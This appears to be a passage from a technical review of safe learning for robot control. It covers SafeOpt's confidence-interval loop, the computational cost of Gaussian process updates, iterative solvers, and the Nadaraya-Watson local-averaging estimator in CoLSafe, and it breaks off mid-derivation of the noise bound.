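# The computational cost of safe learning as data accumulates, and methods whose cost grows sublinearly

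## What safe learning methods guarantee and how they use data

Safe learning, a part of machine learning and control engineering, is learning by trial on a real system where a bad trial can do harm. A robot can hit something, a drone can crash, and badly chosen electrical stimulation can hurt a patient. A safe learning method uses the result of each trial to choose the next setting to try, with a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, no trial will break a stated safety constraint. The guarantee depends on estimating how safe the untried settings are. Most methods make that estimate with Gaussian processes, a statistical tool whose updates become slower with every observation. This limits how long such a method can keep learning, especially on the small computers inside robots. Several groups have therefore looked for estimators whose computation per update grows sublinearly,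 that is, more slowly than the number of observations, and have tried to prove that the guarantee still holds with them.

### Tuning a robot arm

In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) tuned the controller of a seven-joint robot arm that has to reach a target point without hitting an obstacle. The controller pulls the hand toward the target like a damped spring. In the hardware experiments, three numbers set the spring's stiffness along the three directions of space. Each number ranges from 0 to 1.2, and setting all three to 1 gives the manufacturer's controller.

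A candidate is one full choice of these numbers. The range is continuous, but the proofs behind most safe learning methods assume a finite set of candidates, so the engineer lays a grid over the range and uses its D points as the candidate set. The dimension d is the number of coordinates that describe a candidate, which is three for this arm.

Two unknown functions describe what a candidate a does. The reward f(a) is high when the arm follows its path accurately. The constraint function g(a) measures safety. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) gives the distance between robot and obstacle as an example. This distance changes during a motion, so *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) suggests using the smallest distance along the whole trajectory. A candidate is safe if g(a) ≥ c,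 where c is the safety threshold. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, a motion that passes the obstacle at 4 centimetres is a violation even though the arm touches nothing. If there are several constraints, a safe candidate must meet all of them.

To learn about f and g, the engineer runs the arm with one candidate, and the sensors measure the reward and the constraint value with some random error. Each such set of measurements is a data point, and n is the number of data points so far.

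No data exist before the first trial to show that it is safe, so safe learning methods start from a safe seed, a small set of candidates that the engineer already knows to be safe. The seed may perform very badly. For the arm, it would be enough to use settings under which the arm barely moves. Baumann and colleagues used the manufacturer's controller as the seed in their hardware experiments.

### What the guarantee covers

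The guarantee in this literature has the form

P[ g(a) ≥ c for every candidate a tried in the whole run ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ, the failure probability, is a small number that the user picks. The words "in the whole run" stand inside the probability, and a great deal hangs on that. Suppose a method carried a 1 percent risk in each single trial, independently of the others. Over 400 trials it would then have about a 98 percent chance of at least one violation. A guarantee for the run as a whole has to budget for all the trials together.

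The probability refers to the measurement noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the unknown function itself is fixed. With δ = 0.05, if an engineer repeated the entire tuning campaign many times on the same arm, with fresh noise each time, at most about one campaign in twenty would contain any violation.

Many methods called safe reinforcement learning give a weaker or different guarantee than this one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a budget on average cost, a small probability of violation, safety during training and safety after deployment as separate problems with separate methods. A limit on an average is the easiest to confuse with the guarantee above. An arm that clears an obstacle by 10 centimetres in nineteen trials and hits it in the twentieth has an average clearance of 9.5 centimetres, so it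 can meet a limit on average clearance despite the collision. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitably chosen constraint on an average can imply a constraint on the probability of leaving the safe region, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Berkenkamp and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that methods that improve a controller in small, restricted steps have guarantees that hold only in expectation.

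Some methods produce a safe controller by the end of training but violate constraints along the way. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a primal-dual method, which learns how heavily to penalise violations while it learns the task, violated the constraint markedly during training with both starting penalties tested, while two competing methods stayed safe. Such violations are harmless in simulation but can destroy a physical robot. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls safety during training much harder to ensure and notes that it typically requires extra assumptions, such as an initial safe policy.

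A strict guarantee, which covers the whole run, is appropriate when even a single violation would be unacceptable. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a crash sometimes means only a failed experiment, and that a method that tolerates a few crashes can then explore more aggressively and end with a better controller.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose the arm has run safely with stiffness 0.50. That measurement alone does not rule out a collision at 0.51. If g may jump arbitrarily between neighbouring candidates, data about one candidate give no information about any other, and the learner can never leave its seed. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) calls the problem without assumptions about the function "clearly a hopeless task". The learner therefore has to assume some limit on how irregular g can be, and the literature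 uses two such assumptions.

The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance:

|g(a) − g(a′)| ≤ L · ‖a − a′‖ for all candidates a and a′.

If the constant L is 2 centimetres of clearance per 0.1 of stiffness, then changing the stiffness by 0.1 can reduce the clearance by at most 2 centimetres. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that an engineer can derive such a constant from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation.

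The RKHS norm bound is less direct. It starts from a kernel, a function that takes two candidates and returns a number for how strongly their values are related, usually high for close neighbours and low for distant ones. Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, which consists roughly of the functions you can build by adding kernel-shaped bumps with positive and negative weights. The norm measures the size of a function in this space, and is larger when the function's wiggles are taller or closer together relative to the width of the bumps. The norm bound is the engineer's claim that the true function's norm is at most some number B.

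*PACSBO* (2024) reports that a norm bound set too high can make the learner so conservative that it certifies far fewer candidates than are safe, while a bound set too low can lead it to try unsafe ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues report the same problems with a wrong Lipschitz constant. Researchers disagree about which of the two an engineer can supply more reliably, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) treats both as hard to estimate.

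### Gaussian processes as estimators

A Gaussian process, or GP, is a probabilistic model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Before any data are collected, a typical GP has the same estimate and uncertainty everywhere. A trial at one candidate moves the estimate there toward the measured value and reduces the uncertainty. It has a weaker effect on neighbouring candidates, and the kernel determines how quickly this effect fades with distance. The GP also accounts for the partly redundant information from trials that are close together.

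The GP's uncertainty estimate is a standard deviation at each individual candidate. To stay safe, the learner needs an upper bound β on the distance between the estimate and the true function, and this bound must hold for all candidates and at all times simultaneously. GP theory obtains β by multiplying the standard deviation by a factor that depends on the RKHS norm bound B, the noise level, δ and the amount of information that n measurements can carry. (Papers on GPs often write β for this factor alone; here it means the whole error bound.) The learner therefore cannot compute β without a value for B.

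### SafeOpt step by step

Sui and colleagues combined these pieces in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which they tested on movie recommendations and on recorded data from spinal stimulation in rats. Their version uses one function, whose value is the reward and must also stay above the threshold. Robots need separate functions for reward and safety because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, an aggressive controller can track its path closely on average and still overshoot. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to allow any number of separate constraints. Most later methods, including those whose updates take little computation, keep SafeOpt's loop.

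After n data points, the learner has an estimate μₙ(a) and an error bound βₙ(a) for each function at every candidate a. Each round then runs as follows.

1. **Confidence interval.** The learner forms the interval from μₙ(a) − βₙ(a) to μₙ(a) + βₙ(a). With probability at least 1 − δ, all these intervals contain the true values.
2. **Intersection.** It keeps only the part of the interval that also lies in all earlier intervals for that candidate. If the truth lies in every one of them, it lies in their overlap. The lower end lₙ(a) can then only rise and the upper end uₙ(a) can only fall, even if a later error bound happens to be wider. For the seed, the interval starts at the threshold c, which records the engineer's prior knowledge.
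3. **Growth of the safe set.** The safe set Sₙ contains the candidates that the learner currently certifies. A candidate a′ joins if some a in the previous safe set satisfies lₙ(a) − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ c. With several constraints, a′ must pass this test for each one, though different neighbours may vouch for it.
4. **Potential maximizers.** Within the safe set, the learner marks every candidate whose upper bound on the reward is at least as high as the best lower bound. Any of these could still be the optimum, and it can ignore the others as solutions.
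5. **Potential expanders.** It also marks the safe candidates that could enlarge the safe set. For each one it supposes that the constraint value turns out to equal its upper bound uₙ(a) and checks whether at least one new candidate would then pass the test in step 3.
6. **Choice.** Among all marked candidates, the learner tries the one with the widest interval, that is, the one about which it knows least. The new data point goes into the estimator and the loop starts again.

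At any moment the learner can also name its best guess, the safe candidate with the highest lower bound on the reward.

A one-dimensional example shows how the safe set grows. A single stiffness setting has D = 21 candidates, spaced 0.05 apart from 0.00 to 1.00, and L = 1. After the first trial, at the seed 0.50, the estimate there is 0.40 above the threshold with an error bound of 0.10, so the lower bound is 0.30 above the threshold. The function can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below the threshold within a distance of 0.30. One trial is therefore enough to certify the thirteen candidates from 0.20 to 0.80 as safe. With L = 2, the same trial would certify only the seven from 0.35 to 0.65.

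Now the learner tries the edge at 0.80 and finds an estimate 0.25 above the threshold, again with an error bound of 0.10. The lower bound is therefore 0.15 above the threshold, which adds the candidates 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 to the safe set. At the other edge, 0.20, the estimate is only 0.10 above the threshold, so the lower bound is at the threshold and the safe set does not grow on that side. The upper bound there is 0.20 above the threshold, so the edge remains a potential expander and the learner may try it again. If further trials reduce the error bound to 0.05 and the estimate stays the same, the lower bound rises to 0.05 above the threshold. The candidate 0.15 then becomes safe because the learner has more data, even though the arm behaves exactly as before.

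Mapping the safe region in step 5 can help the engineer find a better controller, even though the map itself is not the goal. Sui and colleagues compared step 5 with a simpler rule that always tries the safe candidate with the highest upper bound on the reward. On 100 random functions, each with 100 different seeds, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not try poor candidates at the edge of the safe set, and so did not reveal what lay beyond them.

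Even a perfect run can miss safe candidates. If a band of unsafe candidates separates two safe regions and the seed lies in one of them, the learner cannot reach the other, because every step has to start from a certified neighbour. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the reachable set, which contains the candidates one could certify step by step from the seed if one knew the function to within a small error ε. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt stays safe throughout and, after finitely many trials, returns a candidate whose reward is within ε of the best in that set.

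### Where the data enter

The safety half of that proof is short, and it shows what a replacement for the GP would have to deliver. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose every candidate in the previous safe set is safe, and a new candidate a′ joins because of a neighbour a. Then

c ≤ lₙ(a) − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≤ g(a) − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≤ g(a′).

The first step is the rule for joining the safe set, the second holds because the true value lies inside its interval, and the third is the Lipschitz condition. So a′ is safe, and the argument repeats for the next round. Only the second step depends on chance. If the intervals contain the true values everywhere and at all times, no trial can violate the constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues also describe a variant that drops L and certifies a candidate when its own lower bound clears the threshold. This variant is safe for the same reason, but it is difficult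 to prove that it fully explores the reachable set.

The safety guarantee no longer holds if the error bound is too narrow, and this happens in practice. The theoretical multipliers for GPs are often so large that exploration stalls, so published implementations have commonly replaced them with a constant such as 2. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a synthetic function with the constant 2, and 2,862 of the runs contained a safety violation. They had set the Lipschitz constant L slightly above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid, so it probably did not cause the violations. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same multiplier on a real quadrotor and encountered no unsafe setting in 30 trials. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because about seven in ten single runs would also have no violation at the failure rate of the synthetic test.

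Data points thus enter the loop in two places, the estimate μₙ(a) and its error bound βₙ(a). Every other step, from the intersection to the choice of the next trial, uses only the finished intervals and the distances between candidates, so its cost depends on D and not on n. With a GP, both the estimate and the error bound depend on all n data points together, including how each point relates to every other, so their cost grows with n. The safety proof does not require the intervals to come from a GP, which allowed Baumann and colleagues to keep the SafeOpt loop and replace the estimator inside it.

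## How the cost of an update is counted, and why Gaussian processes become expensive

After each trial in the SafeOpt loop, the estimator incorporates the new data point, and the computation this takes is the update cost. Before the next trial, it computes an estimate and an error bound at the candidates, and the computation for one candidate is the query cost. An algorithm can shift work from one to the other. If it only appends each measurement to a list, an update takes one step regardless of the list's length, but every query must read the whole list. A low update cost therefore means little unless the query cost is also reported.

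Over a long run, cumulative cost and memory also matter. The cumulative cost is the total work done up to the n-th data point, and memory is how many numbers the computer has to keep. Computation is measured in operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A cost is "of order n²" if it stays within a fixed multiple of n² for large n, so that doubling the data makes the step take about four times as long.

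An algorithm's worst-case, amortised and expected costs can also differ. Suppose a program stores its data in a block of memory and, whenever the block is full, copies everything into a block twice the size. Most additions take one step, but the 1,025th first copies 1,024 old entries, so the worst-case cost of an addition is of order n. Over n additions, the program makes fewer than 2n copies, so the amortised cost, which is the total divided by the number of additions, does not grow with n. An expected cost is an average over chance, such as the random order in which the data arrive, and an unlucky order can be much slower. The amortised cost matters to an engineer waiting for a whole tuning campaign to finish. A control loop needs a bound on the worst-case cost because it has a deadline in every cycle, and one late update in a thousand can leave the robot without a fresh command.

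### What has to stay fixed

"Sublinear in n" describes how cost grows with n when all other variables are fixed. The easiest of these to overlook is D, the size of the candidate set. A grid with 20 values per coordinate has 8,000 candidates in three dimensions and 64 million in six. An estimator that keeps one running total per candidate does the same amount of work for every data point, but on the six-dimensional grid it needs 64 million totals.

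Dimension can also affect the amount of computation directly. A search tree finds a candidate's neighbours quickly by ruling out whole regions at once, and in many dimensions it can rule out far fewer of them. The precision the engineer asks for matters too. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions multiplies D by eight, and a smaller error bound takes more trials to reach. Growth of "order log n" therefore applies for a fixed d, D and precision, and the computation may grow quite differently if the engineer raises any of them along with n.

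### The two formulas

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the candidates tried so far and y the list of the n values measured for one function. The values of the kernel k for all pairs of trials fill a table K with n rows and n columns. Adding the noise variance σ² to each entry on the diagonal gives the matrix H = K + σ²I. For a candidate a, the vector kₙ(a) lists the kernel values between a and each of the n trials. A GP whose estimate is zero before any data then gives

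μₙ(a) = kₙ(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ y,

sₙ²(a) = k(a, a) − kₙ(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ kₙ(a).

The first line is the estimate, or mean. The second is the variance, whose square root sₙ(a) is the standard deviation used in the error bound βₙ(a). The variance starts at k(a, a), and the data can only reduce it.

The inverse H⁻¹ takes the most computation, and a small example shows why the GP needs it. Let k(a, a) = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and let the first trial be at a setting whose kernel value with a is 0.8. The variance at a falls by 0.8²/1.25 = 0.512, from 1 to 0.488. The engineer then repeats the trial. Subtracting another 0.512 would make the variance negative, which is impossible. The inverse accounts for the fact that both trials measured the same thing, and gives the correct variance of 0.431.

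### Counting the operations

In practice, programs use the Cholesky factorisation instead of computing the inverse. It splits H into a product R Rᵀ, where R has only zeros above its diagonal. The algorithm works through the columns one by one, and at each column it corrects all the entries that remain below and to the right. With m columns left, there are about m²/2 such entries, and each needs a multiplication and a subtraction, so the column takes about m² operations. The total over all columns is about n³/3 operations.

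Once R is available, the remaining steps take fewer operations. Solving a system of equations with a triangular matrix takes only about n² operations, because the unknowns can be found one after another. Two such solves turn y into the vector H⁻¹y, which can be reused for every candidate. The mean at one candidate is then a sum of n products, which takes on the order of n operations. The variance requires a separate triangular solve for each candidate, which takes on the order of n² operations.

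A new data point adds one row and one column to H and leaves the existing entries unchanged. The old R therefore stays valid, and one triangular solve gives the single row that must be added to it. Lederer, Ordóñez Conejo and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Process-Based Real-Time Learning for Safety Critical Applications*, call this a rank-one update and say it takes order n² operations, compared with order n³ for a fresh factorisation.

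| n | Fresh factorisation, n³/3 | Incremental update, n² | log₂ n | Memory for the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 333,000 | 10,000 | 6.6 | 80 kB |
| 1,000 | 333 million | 1 million | 10.0 | 8 MB |
| 10,000 | 333 billion | 100 million | 13.3 | 800 MB |

The memory column assumes eight bytes per number. The logarithm represents an estimator that searches by repeatedly halving the data, and it omits a constant factor that may be large. At ten billion operations a second, a fresh factorisation in the last row takes about 33 seconds and an incremental update takes 10 milliseconds.

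### Are Gaussian processes cubic?

Fitting a GP from scratch to n data points takes order n³ time, but a well-written program updates an existing fit in order n² time. The cubic scaling often quoted in papers on safe learning applies only to the fit from scratch.

Over a whole run, a program that refits at every step performs 1³/3 + 2³/3 + … + n³/3 operations, or about n⁴/12. One that extends the old factor performs 1² + 2² + … + n², or about n³/3. For 10,000 data points on the processor above, refitting takes 23 hours and extending the factor takes 33 seconds. "Cubic" therefore also describes the total operation count of a run with incremental updates, which may be one source of the confusion.

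Baumann and colleagues call GP regression cubic "in its naive implementation" and mention quadratic implementations, but add that these cannot structurally change the growth. The exponent does fall by one. They are right, though, that an exact update of this kind stays well above linear growth. A fair comparison sets a sublinear estimator against n² per update, and the advantage is then smaller than a comparison with n³ suggests. (On a fixed list of candidates there is also a way to update a GP at a cost that depends on D instead of n.)

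Updates take cubic time again if the learner keeps adjusting the kernel. Engineers commonly choose the kernel's length scales and the noise level by maximising the likelihood of the data, and a new length scale changes every entry of K, so the old factor cannot be reused. *GpFlash* (Marchildon, 2026) states that this training takes order n³ time and order n² memory. The safety theory behind SafeOpt assumes a kernel chosen in advance, so a learner that follows the theory can use incremental updates throughout.

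### From one candidate to a full round

A SafeOpt round needs intervals for every candidate and every function. With 8,000 candidates, 400 data points, one reward and one constraint, the variances take 8,000 × 400² operations per function, or 2.6 billion for both. Two fresh factorisations would take only 43 million. A full set of variance queries takes more operations than a fresh factorisation whenever the number of candidates D exceeds a third of the number of data points n, as it nearly always does in the early and middle part of a run. Möllmann, Pflüger and Strack (2026), in *GPU-Resident Gaussian Process Regression Leveraging Asynchronous Tasks with HPX*, also note that the variance step becomes increasingly demanding relative to the factorisation for large test sets.

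Programmers can reduce this computation in two ways. The variance formula does not contain y, so a program can compute the variances once for all functions with the same kernel and noise level. It can also store the result of each candidate's triangular solve and add one entry to it per trial. This takes order n operations per candidate instead of n², but requires storing n · D numbers. In the example, that is about 6 million operations per round and 26 megabytes of storage.

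The learner also searches for potential expanders by comparing safe candidates with those outside the safe set. In the worst case, half of the D candidates are safe and the learner compares D²/4 pairs, which is 16 million for 8,000 candidates and one constraint. This number does not depend on n, and an estimator that needs less computation does not reduce it. In the example, the search already takes more work than the GP when solves are stored.

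The time a whole round takes is therefore a poor measure of how much computation the estimator needs. In a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, SafeOpt needed about an hour on a laptop to choose a trial after about 400 episodes. Factorising a 400-by-400 matrix takes only about 21 million operations, so nearly all of that hour must have been due to other steps or to the way the program was written.

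### When the growth matters

Data accumulate quickly when learning happens inside a control loop, because each data point is a single sensor reading taken during the motion rather than the result of a complete trial. Lederer and colleagues estimate that cars, drones, robot arms and combustion engines require roughly 100 to 10,000 updates per second. Controllers that plan ahead by simulating possible futures need several predictions for each command, so their prediction rates are even higher.

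At 100 updates a second, the processor above has 10 milliseconds for each update, enough for 100 million operations. An update that takes n² operations fits in that time until n reaches 10,000, which happens after 100 seconds. At 10,000 updates a second, the limit is n = 1,000, reached after a tenth of a second. These figures exclude the time needed for queries.

In *Personalized Rehabilitation Robotics based on Online Learning Control* (Tesfazgi, Lederer and colleagues, 2021), a person moved a handle in a plane along a prescribed path while a robot learned that person's forces in order to assist. The GP model ran at 200 updates and predictions a second and had collected about 10,000 data points by the end of one run. By then, an exact update would have needed 100 million operations for each of the two directions of movement, and an update was due every 5 milliseconds. Tesfazgi and colleagues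 describe exact GPs as typically too slow for such control loops, and they used a tree of small GPs instead.

Small embedded processors reach the limit earlier. A processor that performs 100 million operations a second and makes 100 updates a second can handle 1,000 data points, or ten seconds of data. At that size the matrix takes up 8 megabytes, or 4 if the program stores only one triangle, and many microcontrollers have less memory than that. A device with a slower loop also reaches the limit if it keeps learning for long enough.

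For a few hundred physical trials, the growth of computation with n hardly matters. If each run of the robot arm takes 30 seconds, 400 trials take more than three hours. The 2.6 billion operations of the last round in the example above take a quarter of a second on the faster processor, even without stored solves. The quadrotor experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues had 30 trials, so n² was only 900. A faster estimator would save no noticeable time there, and if it needed more trials to reach the same result, the experiment would take longer. The size of the candidate set is a more likely obstacle. With six tuned numbers and 64 million candidates, computing the variances after 400 trials takes about 17 minutes per function.

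### Graphics processors and faster libraries

GP software has improved a great deal, which raises doubt about whether the quadratic and cubic costs still matter. Lederer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that exact GPs were in practice limited to about 10,000 data points. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this kind of matrix work because they carry out thousands of simple operations in parallel. Möllmann and colleagues ran the whole GP prediction on one GPU and factorised a matrix for 32,768 data points.

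Their GPU program was faster than their 48-core version above 128 data points, and up to 4.3 times faster for the factorisation. Since the number of operations still grows with the cube of the number of data points, a 4.3-fold speed-up allows only about 63 percent more data in the same time. A factorisation for 32,768 points requires about 12 trillion operations, which would take the GPU more than two seconds even at its theoretical peak speed.

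Careful programming brings similar gains. With 10,000 points in ten dimensions, Marchildon computed the likelihood and its gradient on CPUs 2.6 to 54 times faster than five common libraries, with 9.6 to 35 times less memory. The time still grows as n³ and the memory as n². Marchildon also warns that the GPUs in recent MacBooks calculate only in single precision, about seven decimal digits. This is generally too little, because data points close together make the matrix H very sensitive to rounding.

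### Iterative solvers

Iterative solvers avoid the factorisation. To find the vector w = H⁻¹y, a solver starts with a guess, computes the residual r = y − Hw, which shows how far the guess is from solving the equations, and uses it to improve the guess. It repeats this until the residual is small enough. The best-known iterative solver is conjugate gradients. Each iteration multiplies H by a vector, which takes order n² operations. *Lightweight Gaussian Process Inference in C++ on Metal and CUDA* (2026) points out that the program can recompute the entries of H as needed instead of storing the matrix, which reduces the memory from order n² to order n.

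An iterative solver saves a lot of computation in a single fit to a large dataset, because i iterations take on the order of n² · i operations and i is often much smaller than n. It saves little for a learner that receives one data point at a time, because one iteration over the whole matrix already takes as much computation as a complete incremental update of the Cholesky factor.

In *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference*, Dong, Lin and Hernández-Lobato (2025) start the solver from the previous solution instead of from zero when new data arrive. When they added 100 data points to 1,000 old ones, the previous solution was 70 to 80 percent closer to the new solution than zero was, measured in a norm suited to the problem. The speed-up reached 19 times for the alternating projections solver, but only 1.8 times for conjugate gradients. Warm starts reduce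 the number of iterations, but each pass over the matrix still takes order n² operations.

In *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025) fitted a GP to the largest dataset so far, 331 million New York taxi rides, on GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. In each iteration, their solver picks a block of b data points and corrects the solution for that block only, which takes order bn + b³ operations in the basic version of the method. For a fixed block size, the work per iteration grows linearly with n, but the solver needs many iterations. It reached the accuracy of its closest competitor 14 hours sooner, in 45 percent less time, which implies that one fit took about 17 hours.

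Their theory includes a case in which the solver makes useful progress before it has read the whole matrix, with a number of operations that grows more slowly than n². This progress is limited to the estimate along the directions that the data determine best, and the analysis is of a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiments. None of these results brings the cost of an exact GP update below linear growth.

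### Does the solver's error enter the safety bound?

An iterative solver that stops early only approximates the exact GP estimate, and the safety proof has to account for the added error. The usual error bound βₙ(a) covers the distance from the true function to the exact GP estimate, but not the distance from the exact estimate to what the solver returned.

A bound on the second part follows from the residual r and the formula for the mean:

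|exact estimate − computed estimate| ≤ √k(a, a) · ‖r‖ / σ.

A learner could add this number to βₙ(a) and keep its guarantee, but at common tolerances the number is far too large. Dong and colleagues stop when the residual is 1 percent of the length of y, the value recommended in earlier work for accurate predictions. With k(a, a) = 1, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 measurements of typical size 1, the length of y is 100, the residual may be as large as 1, and the inequality permits an error of 10. The actual error will usually be far smaller, but a safety proof cannot rely on that. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require reducing the residual to a hundred-thousandth of the length of y, which takes more iterations.

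Engineers may also use such a solver without choosing it. According to Marchildon, the popular library GPyTorch switches from Cholesky to conjugate gradients above 800 data points.

The variance requires further computation, because plain conjugate gradients need a separate solve for every candidate, as Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) explain in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*. A solve with i iterations takes at least i times as much computation as the triangular solve that a Cholesky factor allows, and SafeOpt needs the variance at every candidate. Libraries reduce this computation by reusing results between candidates. For the taxi data, Rathore and colleagues report the accuracy of the estimate but not its uncertainty, which a safe learner needs to certify anything. They lacked the memory for the random samples they used to measure uncertainty on smaller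 datasets.

Wenger and colleagues propose a method that includes the solver's error from the start. After i iterations the solver has built an approximation Cᵢ of the inverse H⁻¹, and they use it in the variance formula:

k(a, a) − kₙ(a)ᵀ Cᵢ kₙ(a).

The approximation never removes more variance than the exact inverse would, so an unfinished computation leaves the interval wider. This extra variance measures the uncertainty due to the missing computation and vanishes after n suitable iterations. Wenger and colleagues prove that the combined variance bounds the worst-case error of the computed estimate, and write that such a result generally does not hold for other GP approximations. Their method takes order n² · i operations for the solve and order n · i for each variance. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to linear-time inference and stresses that the protection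 against overconfidence holds for a fixed kernel.

This is close to what SafeOpt needs, but with noisy data the theorem excludes candidates that the learner has already tried, and it measures the size of the function in a space that includes the noise. SafeOpt needs a bound that holds for all candidates throughout the run with probability 1 − δ, and someone would still have to derive it. The intervals may also be wider than necessary. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) finds that with conjugate gradients the estimate is typically much closer to the truth than the variance suggests. SafeOpt certifies fewer candidates when the intervals are wider, so the learner would have to accept a smaller safe set or run more iterations to narrow the intervals.

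## Replacing matrix inversion with local averaging

A GP needs the inverse of H because it compares every data point with every other. Baumann and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe, avoids this step by keeping the SafeOpt loop but replacing the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements. In their 2023 paper, they prove only that CoLSafe is safe. In the 2025 version, they also prove that it finds a good candidate, and they fix the proof of the error bound that both results depend on.

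### A weighted average of nearby trials

The average is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which E. A. Nadaraya and G. S. Watson published in separate papers in 1964. To estimate a function at candidate a, it gives each earlier trial aₜ a weight K_λ(a, aₜ) between 0 and 1 and computes

κₙ(a) = K_λ(a, a₁) + … + K_λ(a, aₙ),

μₙ(a) = [ K_λ(a, a₁) y₁ + … + K_λ(a, aₙ) yₙ ] / κₙ(a),

where yₜ is the value measured in trial t. The bandwidth λ is the radius within which trials count, and any trial farther away than λ has weight zero. The total weight κₙ(a) shows how much data the estimate at a rests on. With the simplest kernel, the box kernel, every trial within λ has weight 1. Then κ is the number of nearby trials and μ is their plain average.

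In an example with λ = 0.1, the learner evaluates the candidate 0.50. Earlier trials at 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 gave constraint values of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.41 above the threshold, and a trial at 0.70 gave 0.60. The estimate at 0.50 is the average of the first three values, 0.37, and κ is 3. The trial at 0.70 has no influence because it is more than λ away. If a candidate has no trial within λ, κ is zero and the error bound is infinite. The learner can then certify that candidate only through the Lipschitz step of the SafeOpt loop, starting from a neighbour it has data on.

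A badly chosen kernel can make a GP's error bound false, because the bound assumes that the true function belongs to the kernel's RKHS and has a norm below B. The Nadaraya-Watson bound assumes only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit on the noise. Its kernel only determines how the data are averaged, so a poor choice makes the bound wider but not false.

Besides vanishing beyond λ, the rule must keep weights inside the window above some positive number, so that every nearby trial adds at least that much to κ. Baumann and colleagues name the cosine kernel as an example, although it violates this condition at the edge of the window, where it falls to zero. This does not affect safety, and trials at the candidate itself still have full weight.

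The estimator needs no table of pairs, because each weight depends only on the distance between one trial and the candidate. The reward and the constraints share the weights, so one pass through the data is enough to estimate them all. In the earlier example with 8,000 candidates and 400 data points, each round requires 3.2 million weights, so a plain pass is no faster than a GP program that stores its triangular solves, but it uses less memory because it stores only the data points. Its query time grows linearly with n. Most of the weights are zero, however, so a program that finds the nonzero ones without reading the whole list can make that growth sublinear.

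### The bias limit

Each measurement yₜ is the true value g(aₜ) plus a noise term ωₜ. Let θₜ be the weight of trial t divided by κ, so that the θₜ add up to 1. The error of the estimate then splits into two sums:

μₙ(a) − g(a) = Σ θₜ [ g(aₜ) − g(a) ] + Σ θₜ ωₜ.

The first sum is the bias, the error from using measurements at other candidates. Only trials within λ have weight, and g changes by at most Lλ over that distance. A weighted average of such differences is also at most Lλ, wherever the trials lie.

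At the edge of the safe set, the bias tends to make the estimate too optimistic. All the trials lie on the inner side, where the constraint value is usually higher, so their average overstates the value at the edge. If the trials all lie 0.1 inside the edge and g falls by 1 per unit of distance toward it, the estimate is too high by 0.1. With L = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit Lλ is also 0.1, just enough to cover this error.

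A GP needs the matrix inverse to account for redundant trials. A local average can do without it because its error bound includes the full Lλ for bias however the trials are arranged. Repeating a trial brings fresh noise, which helps average the noise out but does not reduce the bias.

The limit Lλ on the bias is often higher than necessary. The same proof would allow a limit of L times the weighted average distance between the trials and a. In the example above, the distances are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.08, so this limit is 0.05 instead of 0.1. It would be zero if all the trials took place at a. Baumann and colleagues use the simpler limit Lλ in their theorems.

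### The noise limit and adaptive data

The noise sum would be easy to bound if the engineer had fixed the list of trials in advance. But a safe learner chooses each trial based on earlier results, which can bias an average even when every measurement is unbiased. Suppose the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability, and the learner repeats a trial only if the first result was too low. Half the time, it stops after one trial with an error of +σ. Otherwise, it runs a second trial, and the error of the average is 0 or −σ with equal probability. The expected error is therefore σ/4, so the learner overestimates the value on average.

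Before any division, the noise sum in this example still has an expected value of zero, because it is +σ half the time and otherwise 0 or −2σ. The proof therefore works with the sum and divides by κ only at the end. Baumann and colleagues took this technique from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, who developed it in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards.

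The noise ωₜ in trial t has to be conditionally sub-Gaussian, meaning that, given everything that happened before the trial, the average of exp(γωₜ) is at most exp(γ²σ²/2) for every number γ fixed before the trial. Normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ satisfies this, and so does any bounded noise with mean zero if σ is large enough. The noise level may vary between candidates as long as σ covers the worst case. A sensor with a constant offset violates the assumption because its noise doesn't have mean zero.

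Now fix one candidate a and let wₜ be the weight of trial t. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the noise. In trial t the capital changes by the factor

exp( ξ wₜ ωₜ / σ − ξ² wₜ² / 2 ),

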